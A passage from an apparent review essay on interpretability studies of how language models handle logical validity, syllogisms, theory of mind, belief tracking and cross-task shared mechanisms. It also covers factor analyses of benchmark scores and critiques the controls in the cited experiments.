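The rank needed for logic generally fell with depth. A rank-2 subspace was enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and a rank-1 subspace was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. Ablating these subspaces lowered average accuracy from 0.99 to 0.51 on one set of test arguments and from 0.97 to about 0.5 on two others. The models could still answer factual questions, recall words from a list, name the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour, and multiply. Retaining only these subspaces kept accuracy on logic at 0.96 or above but lowered accuracy on the other tasks to chance or below.

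Three sets of controls make this more convincing than most evidence for reasoning components. In the first set, which varied the wording, the subspaces also worked for nonsense words and for three phrasings not used in the search, such as "The set of trains is a subset of the set of bolts".

The second concerns the answer format. Most of the other tasks also used the labels 1 and 2, so a subspace that only encoded the choice between these labels should have affected them too. Kean and Boix-Adsera also asked the models the same factual questions with the labels A and B, and had them answer multiplication problems with the number itself instead of a label.

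Finally, they measured how well the models predicted ordinary text. Ablating the subspaces barely changed the predictions, but keeping only the subspaces changed them a great deal.

Some of the other tasks are weaker controls than they seem. The multiplication problems had one-digit factors, such as 4 × 9, which a model may have memorised. Qwen3-8B got only half of the two-digit problems right even when intact, so Kean and Boix-Adsera left those out. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether logic and harder calculation share a subspace.

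The factual score averages 59 sources, three of which test logic. If accuracy on those three fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the average would drop by only 0.015. Separate results for those three would have been a good test of whether the subspace matters for logic in general or only for short conditional arguments.

### A verdict or an inference?

A subspace can carry the result of an inference without containing the mechanism that produced it. Of the four forms, only affirming the first half of the rule and denying the second half are valid. The model therefore has to combine two facts about the second premise, namely which half of the rule it concerns and whether it affirms or denies that half. No weighted sum of these facts separates the valid cases from the invalid ones, as with the monkey's button rule in the example of mixed selectivity. If one direction in the residual stream separates them,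 some earlier component must have combined the facts.

Kean and Boix-Adsera trained probes on each layer to classify arguments as valid or invalid. The probes did this almost perfectly by layer 21 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 in Gemma-4-12B, and the selective subspaces come from about the same depth. In Qwen3-8B, a straight line through the two-dimensional subspace separates valid from invalid arguments, as one would expect if the subspace encoded validity.

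The result for Gemma-4-12B is less clear. When Kean and Boix-Adsera plotted a rank-2 subspace for this model, the arguments clustered by form, so the subspace may still distinguish modus ponens from modus tollens. A rank of 1 also leaves one number at every token position, so later layers could combine the numbers from different positions and complete part of the inference.

Timing could also explain the double dissociation. The model might write every 1-or-2 answer along the same direction but compute the answers to different tasks at different layers. By layer 22, it might have judged the argument but not yet worked out which word was on the list. Ablating the direction there would then erase that judgment, but later layers could still write the other answers. Keeping only that direction would preserve the judgment but remove the information later layers need for the other tasks.

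The results from deeper layers are compatible with this. In Qwen3-8B, keeping only the rank-2 logic subspace also preserved the ability to distinguish sentences from nonsense from layer 26 onwards, and word recall from layer 30. In the last layer tested, ablating the logic subspace cut accuracy on factual questions to zero when the answer labels were 1 and 2 but didn't change it when they were A and B, so that subspace evidently controls the answer format. Gemma-4-12B showed a similar but smaller contrast.

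Kean and Boix-Adsera found each layer's subspace separately, so the one at layer 22 may have little to do with the later ones. They could check by ablating the layer-22 directions at layer 30 and asking factual questions with the labels 1 and 2. They could also change the labels for the logic task, since every argument in the study came with the same instruction.

The results on multi-step deduction are the hardest to reconcile with a logic mechanism. The control task PrOntoQA gives a shuffled list of statements such as "All blints are snicks" and "Hannah is a blint", then asks whether Hannah is a snick. Some questions need up to three steps, and some with false conclusions involve the same error as affirming the consequent. Ablating the logic subspace harmed performance on this task, which suggests that the two kinds of deduction share something. But retaining only the subspace also harmed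 performance. If the subspace contained a general mechanism for deduction, retaining it should have preserved at least some of this ability.

A subspace that carries a judgement of true or false would explain both effects, because the model would need that subspace to report the answer but other information to work the answer out. Kean and Boix-Adsera do not settle on an explanation.

One way to separate the verdict from the inference is to ask the model to draw the conclusion itself, for example by completing "The desk is not pink. If the desk is cool, then it is pink. Therefore, the desk is". If ablating the subspace impaired judgements of validity but not completions, the subspace would hold only the verdict.

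### When the conclusion is believable

People tend to accept an argument when they agree with its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, and language models show it too. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested models with 1,280 syllogisms. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" is valid (assuming that canines exist) but has a false conclusion. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that does not follow. Qwen2.5-32B judged this percentage of each kind correctly:

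| Syllogism | Answering at once | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

When the model answered immediately, its accuracy on valid arguments was 39.1 points higher if the conclusion was believable than if it was not. On invalid arguments, its accuracy was 30.5 points higher if the conclusion was unbelievable. The content effect, measured as the average of these two differences, was 34.8 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to about 10 points.

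To look for the cause, Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a validity vector by averaging the model's activity over the arguments it labelled valid and subtracting the average over those it labelled invalid. They computed a plausibility vector in the same way, from single statements the model labelled true or false. Adding or subtracting either vector in late layers could flip nearly all the corresponding judgements.

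The validity and plausibility vectors also pointed in similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.48 and 0.64. But the validity vector had little in common with the vectors for two unrelated judgements, including whether a request was harmful. In some late layers, the plausibility vector flipped judgements of validity, and the validity vector flipped judgements of truth.

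So at least part of what looks like a "valid" direction may be a more general "true" direction. This matters for the logic subspace because few of Kean and Boix-Adsera's comparison tasks ask whether something is true. In the factual questions, the correct option appears at random as 1 or 2, so the label does not mean "true". PrOntoQA does ask for a judgement of truth, and ablating the logic subspace hurt the model's performance on it. A simple further control would be to ask the model whether "Some dogs are cats" is true with the subspace ablated. Kean and Boix-Adsera's nonsense words rule out plausibility as the source of the right answers, but they don't show what else the subspace does when a conclusion is believable.

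Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, greater overlap between the directions was associated with a stronger content effect. But step-by-step reasoning weakened the effect without significantly changing the overlap, so the overlap cannot fully explain content effects.

Reasoning in steps doesn't always help, either. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that apparently reasoned through an argument for "No birds are cows" and called it valid, although the premises did not support the conclusion. According to earlier research summarised in *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on judging syllogisms, larger models make fewer mistakes but still have the same biases as people.

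Bertolazzi and colleagues reduced the bias by adding a vector that represents the difference between judging validity and judging truth. In Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the content effect from 34.8 to 7.2 points but raised accuracy only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The model's errors depended less on belief but were almost as common. If the model had an accurate judgement of validity that belief merely distorted, one might expect a bigger gain in accuracy, though the added vector may have caused some errors itself.

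### Circuits for drawing conclusions

Circuit studies come closer to the steps that produce an answer. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, gave the small model GPT-2 Medium prompts such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". They counted a completion as correct if the model preferred "C" to "B", the term the two premises share. They traced the following process:

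1. Some heads recognise "all A are" from the first premise and favour "B", which is wrong here.
2. Induction heads detect that "B" occurs in both premises.
3. A head in layer 11 uses this information to suppress "B".
4. Later heads carry the remaining information to the end of the prompt, and the model answers "C".

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and note that it differs from how an expert would apply rules of logic. The mechanism may not be specific to valid arguments. A mechanism that only suppressed the repeated term would also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with "C", which doesn't follow from the premises.

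For arguments about letters, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient, and it still worked with numbers in place of the letters or "Each" in place of "All". With real words it was still necessary, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true, as in "All men are humans", and not when they were false, as in "All people are blond". Other heads apparently contribute knowledge of the world, which is consistent with the content effects in larger models.

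Kim and colleagues also tested the circuit on all 15 forms of syllogism that are valid without further assumptions. It was necessary and sufficient for five affirmative forms, including all four that GPT-2 Medium completed with at least 60 percent accuracy. On the worst form the model scored 4 percent, so it nearly always ranked the shared term above the correct one. The researchers conclude that the mechanism transfers between forms but is not a set of abstract logical rules.

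*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* studies a different task, in which each prompt states facts and then an expression, such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is" (answer "True"). The models process the facts mainly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. This order holds even when the expression comes before the facts in the prompt.

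*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* sorts the important heads into three groups. Splitting heads attend to the commas between statements, transmission heads gather information within a statement, and fact-retrieval heads look back at the words "True" and "False". The table shows how the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers changed in Qwen3-14B after ablation of 32 heads from each group:

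| Heads ablated | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Fact-retrieval | −0.58 |
| Transmission | −0.51 |
| Splitting | −0.21 |
| Random heads from outside the three groups | +0.05 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating any of the three groups lowered accuracy by about the same amount, and in Mistral-7B, ablating random heads also lowered it a great deal. The groups depend, too, on the researchers' scoring formula, which weighs six features of a head's attention and gives every selected head one of the three labels, even if none fits well. In Qwen3-8B, the formula labelled 370 of 1,152 heads, about a third.

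None of the three groups determines that "¬A or ¬B" is true when B is false. The feed-forward layers may do this, but the study established only when those layers matter, not what they compute. *A Implies B* (2024), an earlier study of models with up to 27 billion parameters, attributes the work to separate heads that locate the relevant rule, move information, process it and select the answer. Its problems used only chains of "if-then" rules, so the processing heads are candidates for at most one kind of inference.

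### Working with roles instead of words

To apply a rule to any subject, a model needs to represent the roles in the rule separately from the words that fill them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two sequences of arbitrary words that followed the same pattern, either ABA or ABB, and then the first two words of a third. For example, after "lamp fish lamp" and "road milk road", the correct completion of "coat tree" is "coat". The model answered correctly 95 percent of the time.

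"Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models" describes three stages in how models complete word patterns such as ABA or ABB. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and mark the last one as an A or a B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these marks to predict whether the missing word is an A or a B. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word that this letter stands for in the incomplete pattern.

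Yang and colleagues used a pair of prompts to separate a word's role from the word itself. "Fish lamp lamp" and "lamp fish lamp" end in the same word, but that word has role B in the first and role A in the second. If copying a head's activity from one prompt to the other changes which role the model predicts, the head must carry information about the role. Ablating the heads with the largest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. However, the control was easy to beat because it ablated the heads with the smallest effects in the same layers. Ablating random heads would have been a stricter comparison.

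This mechanism is evidence of abstraction, but the task is induction in Peirce's sense, since the model infers a rule from examples. The abstraction is also incomplete, because the outputs of the first two groups of heads still carried some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might help explain content effects.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small models from scratch on a version of this task with one example. The models developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two kinds. To solve the task, they instead stored the two words of the incomplete sequence in separate subspaces and rotated these subspaces according to the rule to bring the right word into position for the output.

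Li and Webb also found that a model can do well without treating the roles as abstract. In one experiment, each word always played the same role during training, and the models scored near the maximum on new sequences of that kind. But when they swapped the internal representation of A for that of B, these models almost never switched to the other rule's answer. Models trained on words that could play either role switched 98 percent of the time. Even networks with no attention heads showed the symbolic pattern when their training data varied enough, so the mechanism need not consist of attention heads.

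### Do the studies find the same parts?

They mostly do not, partly because they ask models to do different things:

| Source | Task | Parts identified |
|---|---|---|
| Kean and Boix-Adsera | Judge whether an argument is valid | One or two directions in a middle layer |
| Bertolazzi and colleagues | Judge whether an argument is valid | A late direction that overlaps with plausibility |
| Kim and colleagues | Complete a syllogism | Heads that suppress the shared term and copy others |
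| *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* | Evaluate a logical expression | Heads that mark boundaries, pass on information and look up truth values |
| Yang and colleagues | Continue a pattern | Heads that assign roles, predict a role and fetch a word |

Each of the attention-head studies describes heads that find information in the prompt and move it to where the model uses it. This fits the earlier evidence that heads specialise most clearly in retrieval. The task-specific steps have less in common. For example, suppressing a repeated word helps to complete "All A are B. All B are C", but not to evaluate "¬A or ¬B". A common mechanism for logic would have to be in the steps that these studies describe least well, such as the computations in the feed-forward layers.

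The heads and the subspace could also be parts of the same process. Heads might collect the premises, other components might combine them, and the result might appear in the low-rank subspace. Researchers can test this in Qwen3-8B, the only model in which they have looked for both the propositional heads and the logic subspace. If ablating the fact-retrieval heads removed the difference between valid and invalid arguments in the layer-22 subspace, those heads would supply part of its input. Ablating the subspace while the model evaluates "¬A or ¬B" would be even more informative. If accuracy stayed high, the subspace would be used to judge conditional arguments rather than logic in general.

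## Does commonsense have its own machinery or use shared mechanisms?

Unlike logic, commonsense is tied to one subject matter, everyday life, and a single question about it can take several operations. Take a short story. On a hot afternoon, Maya leaves a box of wax crayons on the dashboard of her car and goes into a shop. While she is inside, her brother moves the box to his bag. The table splits a physical and a social question about this story into steps, with labels from Ma and colleagues' list:

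| Label | What would have happened to the crayons on the dashboard? | Where will Maya look for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The crayons were on the dashboard on a hot afternoon | The crayons were on the dashboard, and her brother moved them while she was in the shop |
| Knowledge recall | Parked cars get very hot in the sun, and wax melts easily | People don't know about a change they haven't seen or heard about |
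| Inference | The crayons would have melted | Maya thinks they are still on the dashboard, so she will look there |

All these labels also apply to questions that nobody would call commonsense, and a model might simply recall that crayons melt in hot cars. The social question also requires the model to keep track of where Maya thinks the crayons are separately from where they actually are. So if commonsense has its own machinery, the most likely candidates are a store of everyday facts and a mechanism for representing other people's beliefs.

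### Editing everyday knowledge

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) looked for where language models store commonsense knowledge. They applied MEMIT, the successor to the fact-editing method ROME, to commonsense judgements, which often have several right answers. An apple can be green or red, for example, but not transparent. MEMIT worked poorly until they varied the words at which they made the edit and changed how they chose the layers. They concluded that commonsense judgements are causally associated with localised, editable parameters.

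It makes sense that the choice of words mattered, because a fact about the Space Needle depends on a name, while the oddness of "people drink sand" comes from the verb and object together. But as with facts, a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores the information and no evidence about inference. Editing a model to treat transparent apples as plausible would not show where it infers that the crayons would melt.

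### Weights that matter for theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Wu, Guo and colleagues (*Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, 2025) looked for individual model weights that this ability depends on. For each weight, they squared the gradient of the loss on theory-of-mind questions and averaged over examples to estimate how steeply the loss would rise if the weight changed. They picked the top-ranked weights, dropped any that also ranked highly for ordinary web text, and set those that remained to the average of the other weights in the same matrix.

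Changing as little as 0.001 percent of the weights lowered theory-of-mind scores, while random changes had no such effect. In one type of question, a bag of popcorn has a label that says "chocolate", and the model has to say what a character thinks is inside. These are percentages of correct answers before and after the change:

| Model | Character has seen only the label | Character knows the contents | Average of eight question types |
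|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 66.0 → 32.0 | 94.5 → 81.5 | 61.7 → 49.0 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 87.5 → 96.0 | 89.5 → 66.5 | 60.8 → 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.5 → 54.5 | 77.0 → 40.0 | 38.3 → 38.1 |

Only the first model's results are consistent with damage to its ability to represent beliefs. The other two got better at questions about false beliefs and worse at questions about true ones, perhaps because they became more likely to answer "chocolate" whatever the character knew. Wu, Guo and colleagues also tried 25 cutoffs per model and reported the one that lowered theory-of-mind scores most, which probably exaggerates the effect.

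The damage extended well beyond social questions. The altered models were worse at repeating a passage word for word, and most of them scored lower on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Wu, Guo and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position encoding, which most current models use to represent word order by rotating the vectors that attention heads compare. Changing the sensitive weights disrupts these rotations. Jamba, which lacks this encoding, showed no such sensitivity, and its average score rose slightly.

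A model that can't keep track of positions in a text will fail to answer correctly where Maya left the crayons, and it will also fail at many other tasks. In a Stevens Institute of Technology news release, Zhang, one of the researchers, similarly says that models form internal "beliefs" using patterns that track the positions of words and the relationships between them.

Functional localizers failed to find reliable theory-of-mind units in earlier studies, but they give similar evidence when researchers use more material. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,400 new localizer items with the help of GPT-5 and tested 20 models. Zeroing the units they found lowered scores on theory of mind and on pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words) slightly more than zeroing the least responsive units did. However, only three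 of their eight localizers had a clearly or marginally larger effect than this control, and the effect on pragmatics was not reliably larger than the effect on general language tests.

In a further test on some of the models, zeroing the units hurt entity tracking, the task of remembering which object is where, about as much as it hurt theory of mind. Entity tracking doesn't require reasoning about minds, so the units may serve a process that both tasks need. Other researchers have traced such a process in detail.

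### The lookback mechanism, step by step

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories with two characters, two containers and two drinks. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model goes through these steps:

1. It marks the order in which things appear. Bob, the bottle and the beer each get a marker for "first", and Carla, the cup and the coffee each get one for "second".
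2. It copies the markers for each character and container to the drink they go with. The position of "coffee" now holds "second character, second container", next to the drink's own marker, "second drink".
3. When the question comes, it copies the markers for "Carla" and "cup" to the last token of the prompt.
4. Attention heads at the last token match these markers with the copies at "coffee" and bring back "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
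5. Later heads match "second drink" with the marker at "coffee" and bring back the word itself. This is the answer lookback.

In each lookback, one copy of a marker stays beside the information and another goes to the place where that information is needed, so attention can connect the two. This suits a model that reads a story before the question, because it can label information and retrieve it later instead of preparing an answer to every possible question.

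The best evidence comes from an experiment that distinguishes a marker from the word it leads to. The researchers ran the model on a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea. They then copied the activity at the last token from this run into the run on the original story, one layer at a time. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activity already contains the word. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The activity at these layers must have contained something like "first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story, where the first drink is beer.

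Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story says that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know what is in her cup. Otherwise, the model should answer "unknown". Prakash and colleagues copied activity from a story where the character could see to a version where he couldn't. Copying it at the sentence about visibility changed the answer only in layers 10 to 23, and copying it at the question and answer tokens changed the answer only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied activity at both places. A lookback would produce this gap, because changing only one of two matching markers breaks the match.

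Each of these experiments used 80 items that were worded in much the same way and that the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, a separate set of theory-of-mind stories, and to two other models.

Little in the mechanism is social. The binding and answer lookbacks would work equally well for a question about what the cup contains, rather than what Carla believes it contains. In the main stories, each character handles a different container, so a character can be ignorant of what a container holds but never mistaken about it. The visibility lookback is the best candidate for a social component, but it may also handle relations that involve no minds, such as whether water from one tank flows into another. That story would have a similar structure, because a connection determines whether a change in one place matters in another.

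### Is anything specific to beliefs?

Maya's case is harder because she is wrong, so the model has to represent two incompatible locations for the same object. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied this with prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The researchers searched for a small subspace that controlled the model's answers about Anna's belief. Copying activity in this subspace from one prompt to another also changed the model's answers about reality, with an effect 87 to 95 percent as large as the effect on its answers about beliefs. The subspace contained a colour, but didn't determine whether that colour was Anna's belief or the truth.

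A different subspace, at the end of the question, controlled whether the model answered with the true colour or the believed one. Steele and colleagues copied activity there from a prompt about another object with another colour. This switched the answer from the true colour to the believed one, or back, but never to the other prompt's colour. The subspaces for selecting beliefs and for selecting reality were nearly separate, and each had little effect on the other kind of selection. Removing the belief subspace from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size had almost no effect.

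This is better evidence for something specific to beliefs than the sparse weights or the localizers provide. The specialisation is still narrow, because the model stores believed and true values in the same way and only selects them differently. Steele and colleagues also describe a companion study in which the model uses the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and other times. "Belief" may therefore be too specific a name for a mechanism that selects any version of events other than the actual one.

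*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, supports the more general reading. It identifies attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that respond when an earlier representation no longer matches the world. These heads affect the answer whether the representation is a person's belief or a photograph. If models use one mechanism for both, a localizer that subtracts the response to photograph stories from the response to belief stories will cancel out the mechanism it's meant to find.

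### Sharing across tasks and formats

Beliefs are one case of the broader question of how often different tasks use the same components. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT2-Medium. In one, the model reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and it has to answer "Mary". In the other, it reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. The circuits for the two tasks shared about 78 percent of their attention heads. Hanna and colleagues later found far less overlap across a wider range of tasks and with a finer unit of comparison.

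Both tasks end with selecting one word from several in the prompt, so the shared heads may show only that retrieval is a common step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) describes two later studies that tested how far such reuse extends. Nainani and colleagues found in 2024 that the circuit for names persisted when the prompt changed but gained some connections. De Varda and colleagues examined in 2026 whether overlap between circuits predicts arithmetic accuracy in digits and words. The paper cautions against assuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting. It compares two tasks with yes-or-no answers and acknowledges that the parts they share may weigh evidence or only produce the answer.

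A model could also share representations between tasks without sharing heads. In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for a subspace that represents a reasoning problem the same way in any format. They wrote out 18 concepts, such as modus ponens and proportional reasoning, in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. The concepts covered five domains: arithmetic, logic, relations, causes and space. None of these domains was labelled commonsense, though causes and space are part of physical reasoning.

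To find the subspace, they averaged a model's activity for each concept over all six formats and extracted the ten directions along which the 18 averages differed most. They then took a prompt in one format and replaced part of its activity with activity from the same concept in another. The measure is how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same:

| Part replaced | Tokens that stayed the same |
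|---|---|
| Ten random directions | About 99% |
| Ten directions that separate concepts | 90–96% |
| Ten directions with the most variation overall | 60–74% |
| Everything | 44–56% |

The gap between the second row and the third suggests that the concept directions are largely compatible across formats. But random directions scored higher still, so a high score can also mean that the replacement barely affected the model. Yuan and Su reply that removing the concept directions does change the model's predictions. The change was small, and removing just five directions that encode format had an effect 14 to 21 times as large in four of the five models. Swapping in the ten directions from a *different* concept would be more informative, because this should change the predictions if the directions carry the concept.

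The prompts also include the conclusion. The English example of modus ponens ends with "Therefore the ground is wet", and the Python version is a function named "modus_ponens", so a model could represent what these texts are about without doing the reasoning. Sharing was also much weaker for code. Replacing all the activity in a mathematical prompt with activity from its English version preserved 65 to 73 percent of the top tokens on average, compared with 16 to 22 percent for a Python prompt.

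A difference in format can be mistaken for a difference in reasoning, just as a shared topic can be mistaken for a shared reasoning mechanism. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes that perfectly separated deductive, inductive and abductive questions in Qwen3-14B. Accuracy dropped to chance once they removed the effects of the questions' source, number of options and response length. But each type of question came from its own source, so this drop was bound to happen. Their steering experiment, which found no functional link between the apparent groups and the model's mode of reasoning, is more convincing.

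### A common workspace

If a model uses different parts to work out that wax melts and that Maya is mistaken, it still needs to make both results available for later processing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude does this through a set of representations they call the J-space. They borrow the idea of a global workspace from a neuroscience theory that most processing in the brain is automatic and inaccessible, but that a person can report, reason with and apply a small part of it in new ways.

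They find the J-space with a tool called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the causal effect of each activation on the model's eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts. Suppose activity in one direction raises the score of "melted" by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 in three contexts. The average is 0.4, and the direction has a stable link to that word. If another direction raises the score by 2 in one context and lowers it by 2 in another, its average is zero, even though its effect in each context is larger. The lens is good at finding content that the model can readily express in words, but it could miss a direction whose effect depends on the context.

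*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the J-space in a band of intermediate layers. According to Gurnee and colleagues, explicit report and flexible inference rely on the J-space, but routine processing does not. On this account, a model might continue a familiar sentence about crayons without the J-space but need it to work out where Maya will look and explain why.

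The method partly builds in the link with verbal report, because the lens selects representations by their effect on the model's words. The claim about inference is more important, since a representation could affect what a model says without contributing to its reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory, so they are well placed to judge the comparison with the brain. They are not entirely independent of the study, though, because they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of its researchers, and the report changed partly in response to their questions.

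### Could specialised neurons and a workspace coexist?

Han and colleagues found that physical and social tasks depend on largely different sets of top neurons. Both sets could still contribute to a common workspace, because neurons add to the residual stream and the J-space is a set of representations within the model's activity, not a set of neurons. One group of neurons could contribute "melted" and another "dashboard", and later components could use either result in the same way. Lookbacks could supply both groups with the relevant details of the story.

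This arrangement predicts that the specialised neurons affect flexible answers mainly through the workspace. Suppose ablating the physical neurons lowers accuracy on new physical questions by 20 points. Researchers could repeat the ablation while holding the J-space at its values from the intact run. If the neurons work through the J-space, most of the lost accuracy should return. If accuracy still fell by 20 points, the neurons would have to affect the answer by another route, and the arrangement would be wrong for those questions.

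It would also be wrong if the J-space were several separate channels, so that removing one part impaired only physical inference and removing another impaired only social inference. Testing this requires physical and social questions with the same answer, because different answer words, such as "melted" and "dashboard", may involve different directions. For example, the answer to both "Where would the crayons have melted?" and "Where will Maya look for the crayons?" is the dashboard.

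The experiments would have to use the same model. Han and colleagues studied open models, while Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, so combining the two approaches looks feasible. The questions would also have to be unfamiliar enough to need flexible inference. Han and colleagues' tasks require an immediate answer, and if a model can answer them by routine processing, the neurons specialised for them might be unrelated to the workspace.

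## What groupings appear when no categories are supplied?

Most of the experiments so far began with a list, such as eight functions or four brain networks, and tested for matching parts. Han and colleagues let an algorithm sort their 46 tasks, but they had picked the tasks to fit four domains. The alternative is to gather scores or activity first, let a statistical method form the groups, and then compare the groups with the psychologists' lists.

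### One factor across many models

Factor analysis, the method behind the CHC model of human abilities, starts from a table of test scores with one row per person. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) uses one row per language model instead, and treats the analogy between models and people as mathematical rather than cognitive.

Suppose many models take tests of reading, arithmetic and logic, and their scores correlate at 0.72 for reading and arithmetic, 0.63 for reading and logic, and 0.56 for arithmetic and logic. A single factor can explain all three correlations if its loadings, meaning its own correlations with the tests, are 0.9 for reading, 0.8 for arithmetic and 0.7 for logic. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings, such as 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for reading and arithmetic. The share of a test's variance that the factor explains is the square of its loading,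 which is 0.81 for reading, 0.64 for arithmetic and 0.49 for logic, or about 65 percent on average.

Early studies disagreed about the number of factors. In 2023 Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, and found three factors. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) lists these as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), comprehension explained the most shared variance (33 percent) and correlated at 0.51 with reasoning. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac instead found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81, plus a second factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

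Three analyses from 2026 also found one dominant factor: *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The table compares them with the 2024 result.

| Source | Data | Variance explained by the first factor | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | Scores of many models | 65.6% | One |
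| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | The WILD dataset | Almost 70% | Up to two |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | None |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | None |

These percentages depend partly on the method. The 90 percent comes from principal component analysis, which includes all the variance in the scores, even the variance unique to each test. In the example with three tests, the first component would account for 76 percent under this method instead of 65. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, correlate at only 0.04 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge. MMLU-Pro is not among the five benchmarks behind the 90 percent, and including it would probably have lowered the figure.

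Once the general factor is removed, little remains that resembles a list of reasoning functions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* reports an additional link between mathematics items and the word problems in GSM8K, which suggests a mathematical ability. But the second component in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* splits the mathematics benchmarks, grouping GSM8K with HumanEval, and MATH (competition problems) with GPQA (very hard science questions). The paper interprets this as a split between execution and reasoning. The two groups also differ in difficulty, though, and the component explains only 7 percent of the variance in five benchmarks, about a third of what a single benchmark contributes.

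### Why a general factor is not a shared part

Like a CHC ability, a general factor is a pattern in how test-takers differ. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 30, 60 and 90 percent on arithmetic and 35, 60 and 85 percent on logic. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation in scores. Yet each model could have entirely separate neurons for arithmetic and logic, as long as more training improved both.

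Some of the general factor comes from scale. In the 2023 study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Ilić and Gignac found a weaker link, with size explaining 25 percent of the variation in their general factor. Models also differ in the amount and quality of their training text, which could raise scores on many benchmarks together.

The lack of a separate factor also doesn't show that a component is missing because, as with people, a component that worked equally well in every model would create no correlation. So the single factor doesn't conflict with Han and colleagues' finding that different domains use largely different top neurons.

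Researchers could learn more about the inside of a model from the scores of damaged copies of it. Bair and colleagues already measure one model's accuracy after switching off many random combinations of attention heads. A factor analysis of such scores would group abilities that tend to fail together. Size and training text would be the same in every copy, so they could not produce the groups, although general damage to a copy still could.

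### Sorting the neurons of one model

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped neurons directly. They measured each feed-forward neuron's activity on thousands of prompts, averaged it over the tokens of each prompt, and scaled it so that neurons were comparable. They then jointly divided the neurons and prompts into *K* modules. Each module pairs a set of neurons with the set of prompts on which those neurons are most active, and every neuron and prompt belongs to exactly one module.

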